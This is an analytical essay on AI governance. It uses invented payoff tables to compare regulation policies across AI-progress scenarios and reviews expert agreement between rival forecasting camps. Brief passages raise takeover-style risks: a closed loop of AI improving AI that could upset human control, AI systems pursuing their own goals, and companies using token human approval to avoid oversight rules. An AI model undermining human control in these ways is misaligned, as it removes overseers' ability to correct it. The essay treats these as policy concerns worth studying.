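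In robust decision-making, analysts start with a policy and look for futures in which it would fail, rather than fitting a policy to the most credible forecast as conventional planners do. The analysts list a wide range of scenarios, including some that few people expect, and estimate how each candidate policy would do in every one. Then they identify the conditions that make a promising policy fail, revise the policy to cope with them, and test it again. People who disagree about which future is coming can do this together, provided they agree on what each policy would achieve in each future.

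### Three policies in three futures

The invented table below shows net benefits to society, in arbitrary units, under slow, gradual and rapid progress in AI. Under slow progress, AI levels off near its present abilities. Under gradual progress, it improves steadily for decades, and under rapid progress, it takes over AI research within a few years.

| Policy | Slow | Gradual | Rapid | Expected value | Largest regret |
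|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 100 | 60 | −200 | 58 | 260 |
| Transparency and state capacity | 97 | 80 | 0 | 82.2 | 60 |
| Strict licensing | 60 | 70 | 60 | 63 | 40 |

The expected values assume a 60% chance of slow progress, 30% of gradual and 10% of rapid. Anyone who accepts those odds and cares only about the average result should choose transparency and state capacity.

Regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best choice for the scenario that occurs. Licensing's largest regret is 40, because it yields 60 under slow progress, where having no rules would yield 100. State capacity's largest regret is 60, under rapid progress. Licensing is therefore the better choice under minimax regret, a rule Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, which favours the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Licensing is also the choice under maximin, which ranks policies by their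 worst outcome, because it never yields less than 60.

Small changes in the payoffs can reverse the choice under minimax regret. If licensing yielded 30 instead of 60 under slow progress, its largest regret would be 70, and the rule would select state capacity. The choice switches when that payoff falls below 40. A government that uses this rule doesn't need probabilities, but it has to know how much damage licensing would do in a world that never needed it, and people disagree about that too.

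Another statistician, Herman Chernoff, objected in 1954 that the rule's choice between two policies can depend on a third that nobody would adopt. Suppose a minister suggests subsidising rapid AI growth, which would yield 125 under slow progress, 40 under gradual and −300 under rapid. This policy's largest regret is 360, far too high for the rule to choose it. But it raises the best possible result under slow progress to 125, which raises licensing's largest regret to 65. The rule then chooses state capacity again, although the results of licensing and state capacity haven't changed.

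The case against no regulation is much less sensitive to such choices. Compared with state capacity, no regulation gains 3 under slow progress and loses heavily otherwise. Even someone who rules out gradual progress should prefer state capacity if they give rapid progress more than about a 1.5% chance. Choosing between state capacity and licensing requires a more definite forecast. If slow progress stays twice as likely as gradual progress, licensing has the higher expected value only when the chance of rapid progress exceeds about 32%.

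State capacity fails under rapid progress. To fix this, the government could add a standby licensing power, to use only when evidence of rapid progress appears. Keeping the power ready lowers the payoff by 2 in every scenario, but if officials use it in time, it adds 50 under rapid progress. The revised policy then yields 95, 78 and 48, and its largest regret falls to 12.

The power won't always work, and it has to work in 40% of rapid futures to break even in expected value. False alarms raise that threshold. If there is a 10% chance that officials impose strict licensing needlessly under slow or gradual progress, the power has to work in more than 90% of rapid futures to be worth having at the original odds. A government worried mainly about its largest regret would tolerate the false alarms, because they do much less harm than a failure under rapid progress.

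### What opposed forecasters agreed on

The invented table assumes that people agree on the payoffs. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, gives some idea of how far real opponents agree on them. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had worked on *AI 2027*, wrote it with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology". Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

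The essay grew out of a workshop that July at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini spent two days there looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

They could agree partly because they considered the years before "strong AGI" separately from the years after it. They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. All six expect AI to behave much like earlier technologies until strong AGI arrives. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal in any way if it arrived within a decade.

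Their shared policies are fairly specific:

- Developers of frontier models should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test the models during and after training.
- Whistleblowers and outside safety researchers need stronger legal protection.
- Governments should build enough technical expertise to follow the industry and evaluate models themselves.
- Today's AI should not control critical systems on its own, including nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies and government decisions.
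- Governments should watch for rapid AI progress behind closed doors, which could be catastrophic because nobody outside could oversee it.

They also think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, a view that campaigners for a halt would reject.

The remaining disputes concern what happens later. Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't expect scaling alone to produce AGI, think that strong AGI would need long experience of the real world, which limits the pace of development. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect automated AI research to remove most of the obstacles, and their median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035. They also think that alignment will become essential because other ways of controlling AI will fail as it becomes superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in those other controls.

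The agreement is good evidence that the listed measures make sense whether the timeline is short or long. It is weaker evidence that everybody could accept them, because the six wanted to find common ground and the group included nobody who wants AI companies left alone or superintelligence prohibited.

### The shared predictions a year later

The six thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore the best human experts on all the tests that companies had cited for their main 2025 models. They thought it might do so even on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles. When the finished test came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's memory-management features.

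SWE-bench, a coding test on their list, has a different flaw. OpenAI audited 138 of the harder problems in the test's most widely used version and reported in February that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, so people can't learn much from a perfect score.

The six also expected that AI would be unable to work alone for long periods before strong AGI, a prediction that has held up worse. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues in the newsletter named after their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from one prompt for about $900. They objected that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they accepted that the experiment added to the "mounting evidence" that agents can keep working for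 very long periods on some kinds of task.

The six also predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Mint's opinion column *Data-centre slowdown*, they contain claimed answers to 377 open questions. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that results without machine-checked proofs could contain errors. If even a modest share of the answers are correct, the prediction has already failed for mathematics, more than two years before the date it was made for.

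It has done better in messier fields. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise their team's August study with the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". In the paper, by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results.

All six thought that at the end of 2029 AI might still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight. Nothing so far contradicts that. Mint's columnist still can't get his bank's chatbot to sort out a transfer, and McKinsey's August survey found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their profits had stayed at 37%.

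Both camps therefore underestimated some of AI's abilities, despite their opposite reputations. Because they can make the same mistake, a government should not treat a prediction as safe just because they agree on it. In particular, their shared expectation that the world will look much the same in early 2029 is a poor reason to delay the measures they recommend.

The results don't confirm the fastest forecasts either. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), the claims about self-improvement, superintelligence and social transformation each combine a view of where AI is heading with a view of how fast and how far it will go. The evidence from 2026 bears more on the direction than on the speed or extent.

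### The case for resilience

In "AI as Normal Technology" (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor propose that governments make resilience their main defence against catastrophe. Resilience is society's ability to absorb harm and recover, and they think it also includes making harm less likely if a shock such as the theft of a powerful model occurs.

Their argument starts from how hard it is to make a model that nobody can misuse. A criminal who asks a chatbot for a persuasive email may be planning a fraud, but a marketing department could make the same request, and the model has no way to distinguish the two. The email filter at the victim's company doesn't depend on that distinction, because it checks for suspicious messages whoever or whatever wrote them. Similarly, a laboratory supplier that screens orders for dangerous genetic material can stop an attacker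 whether they learned from an AI model or a textbook.

They contrast resilience with "nonproliferation", their name for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models, bans on open models and export controls. They argue that drastic restrictions of this kind would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. The main dangers would then come from people using AI to gain power over others, and restrictions would leave the technology with a few companies and governments.

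Concentration also makes technical failures spread further. If thousands of products rely on one model, a single flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms spread through Windows machines in the 2000s. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan adds that restrictions make shocks more sudden. Suppose the length of task that public models can handle normally doubles every seven months, but a restriction holds it still for three years. If a frontier model then leaks, that length jumps about 35-fold at once.

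The jump would be less dangerous if defenders had used the three years well. A company could first let hospitals and software firms use the restricted model to find and repair their weaknesses. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that tests before release can give defenders time to do this. They object to relying on it because open models are only months behind the best closed ones, and a government wanting a longer delay would need ever stricter controls.

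They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens those who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification should be. A tax-funded programme to protect power grids has none of them, while an emergency order banning a model's release may have all three.

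One of their examples is encryption. The American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a back door for the police, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and online banking now depends on the technology. This is a fair warning that officials can misjudge a general-purpose tool. It is less useful for judging a technology that might cause a catastrophe, because the worst that officials feared from encryption was that criminals could talk in private.

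Kapoor and Narayanan make a stronger argument from the history of computer security. For years, free automated tools have found software flaws on a scale that no human could match, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did. But in the early days of the internet, fifteen-year-olds brought down major shopping sites before defences caught up, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and small public agencies to be at real risk this time. Resilience therefore needs public money well before the attacks come.

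If licensing would concentrate power as badly as they fear, its benefit under slow progress should be lower than the 60 in the invented table. Any figure below 40 would make minimax regret favour state capacity.

### Where the two camps pull apart

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups and call the first three "no regret" policies. These cover general protection for democracy and labour markets, the expertise and transparency that good policy depends on, and direct measures such as early warning systems and incident reporting. Almost any policy carries some regret, and state capacity has a regret of 3 in the table if progress is slow. But people with very different forecasts can accept a regret that small.

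The fourth group includes open models, more competition and several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these policies would help with an ordinary technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. That advice is reasonable for regulators, which a legislature can merge later, but much less reassuring for open models, because nobody can recall the copies once they are released.

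In its reply, the AI Futures Project says it doesn't want to ban open models while leaving companies alone, because it expects company models to become dangerous well before open ones do. It also doubts that spreading AI widely would help governments respond to a crisis. For example, a state could tighten sanctions on terrorists quickly more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

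Both sides are partly right, because they judge a response by different standards. A few large institutions are easier for a government to direct than many small ones, but the failure of any one of them does more damage. A government worried about a single dangerous system will care more about control, and one worried about frequent attacks will care more about limiting the damage from each attack.

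The AI Futures Project raises a harder problem for resilience, which is that giving defenders better AI works only when the AI does what they want. If the attackers' and defenders' systems both pursue their own goals, having more of them doesn't protect the defenders. Even so, the project counts Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies" and supports many of their specific proposals.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, rejects nearly everything *AI as Normal Technology* says about the technology itself, but accepts that its conclusions about resilience and decentralisation can still hold. The 2026 essay treats engineered diseases as the most concrete catastrophic risk. This risk is a reason to spend more on resilience as well as to restrict AI, because screening laboratory orders also protects people from such diseases.

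Narayanan has since moved closer to the other camp on one strict measure. In his keynote talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he says his framework is correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In September 2026 he responded to an Anthropic chart showing how much of the company's AI research Claude leads. He denied that the chart implied an intelligence explosion was close, because people still do the work that connects one task to the next. But he wrote that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, could upset human control. He thinks such a loop is a more important and practical target for regulation than thresholds based on computing power.

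Kokotajlo's Plan A would ban the rapid version of the same loop. A target for regulation need not be banned, so the two proposals would probably lead to different laws. Either law would have to define when a loop is closed. A company could claim that its loop isn't closed because an employee approves each change, even if that employee approves 1,000 changes in an eight-hour day, at about 29 seconds each. A useful rule would have to require a review that could realistically lead to a refusal.

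### Will the preparations be ready in time?

Sarma and colleagues recommend similar measures but argue for them differently. They want governments to plan for AGI the way defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, developing responses without first agreeing on how likely the event is. Technical expertise, independent evaluation, trend tracking and international forums would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050, or came from a wholly different method. They recommend saying openly which forecast a policy relies on when it imposes strict safety requirements soon, because such requirements make sense only if transformative AI is close.

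Policies that hold up under any forecast are also timed to suit what they address. Security measures should respond to what a model can do, even before anyone sells it, because a model that can help design a dangerous germ is already a risk inside the developer's laboratory. Support for workers can wait for observable effects on jobs, though governments need years to set up the programmes. Public research should continue steadily, since stops and starts would waste money and skills.

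They doubt that automatic triggers will help much. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were meant to last for years, and policy hardly changed. They would use such milestones to prompt a fresh assessment. But this record is weak evidence against triggers, because no law had attached a consequence to those milestones. If officials tend to ignore milestones, that is also a reason to write the response into law beforehand.

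Their most serious warning is that many preparations won't mature in time if the shortest forecasts are right. In the invented table, suppose that rapid progress arrives two years from now, that any new policy takes five years to become fully effective, and that its protection grows evenly over those years. Both policies would then be only 40% ready:

| Policy under rapid progress | Fully ready | After two years | With one more year |
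|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and state capacity | 0 | −120 | −80 |
| Strict licensing | 60 | −96 | −44 |

Licensing is better by 24 after two years, but one more year of preparation improves the result by 40 under state capacity and by 52 under licensing. On these numbers, starting a year sooner matters more than choosing the stricter policy, so legislators who spend that year debating which to adopt may lose more than they would gain by choosing the better one.

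Some measures, such as a short statute to protect whistleblowers, take much less than five years. Sarma and colleagues recommend prioritizing steps that governments can carry out quickly.

Agreement among experts has not been enough to get these policies adopted in Washington. When Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May, they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, audits and protection for outside researchers, and the White House accord that followed was only voluntary. They blame a political system with too many points where someone can block a bill. Resilience also requires many agencies and local bodies to work together, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order.

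The political argument has moved towards stronger measures. In November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported Geoffrey Hinton's warning that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. If Congress delays the modest measures until a crisis, it may have to choose between doing nothing and imposing restrictions it lacks the experts to enforce.

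### Is a policy that everyone accepts enough?

In the invented table, state capacity provides no benefit under rapid progress, even when it is fully ready. This is partly because of how people reach agreement. Sceptics will accept a measure that does them little harm if they are right, and such a measure usually leaves companies free to do most of what they had planned. A government could learn from disclosure that a company had started a secret intelligence explosion, but the common-ground essay doesn't cover what the government should do next. Winter and Bullock's strategy has much the same gap.

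The six agreed that today's AI should not have autonomous control of technology companies, but this item on their shared list could be stricter than it looks. Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of its AI research work in August 2026, under human supervision. A law based on the principle would have to specify how much of that work AI could lead before supervision became a formality. The six might well disagree about that limit, and they may have agreed on the principle partly because they didn't have to set one.

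Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, look for agreement on goals instead of measures. They argue that humanity needs a way of living with AI that leaves people in meaningful control of their lives, and a global security system stable enough for countries to build it. The two goals depend on each other, and both camps could accept them, but supporters of chip export controls and supporters of a treaty with China could each claim to serve the second. The second goal does expose a weakness in even well-designed domestic measures, because a transparency law in one country does little about a race between several.

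The standby licensing power is one way around this limit, because its burden falls mostly in the future its supporters worry about, where progress is rapid. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of rapid progress at 10%, as in the original table, and a pessimist puts it at 40%. Both still consider slow progress twice as likely as gradual progress. The power works in 80% of futures with rapid progress and has a 10% chance of a false alarm in futures with slow or gradual progress.

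| Expected value | Sceptic | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and state capacity | 82.2 | 54.8 |
| Strict licensing | 63 | 62 |
| State capacity with a standby power | 81.7 | 67.1 |

The pessimist gains about 5 compared with strict licensing, while the sceptic loses only 0.5 compared with state capacity alone. If the false-alarm rate were below about 8%, the sceptic would gain too. The policy offers strong protection against the worst case with little loss to the sceptic, which may be why Narayanan and Kokotajlo both identify closed-loop self-improvement as something to regulate. But in one in five futures where AI advances rapidly, officials would still act too late, and the policy would do no more good than state capacity alone.
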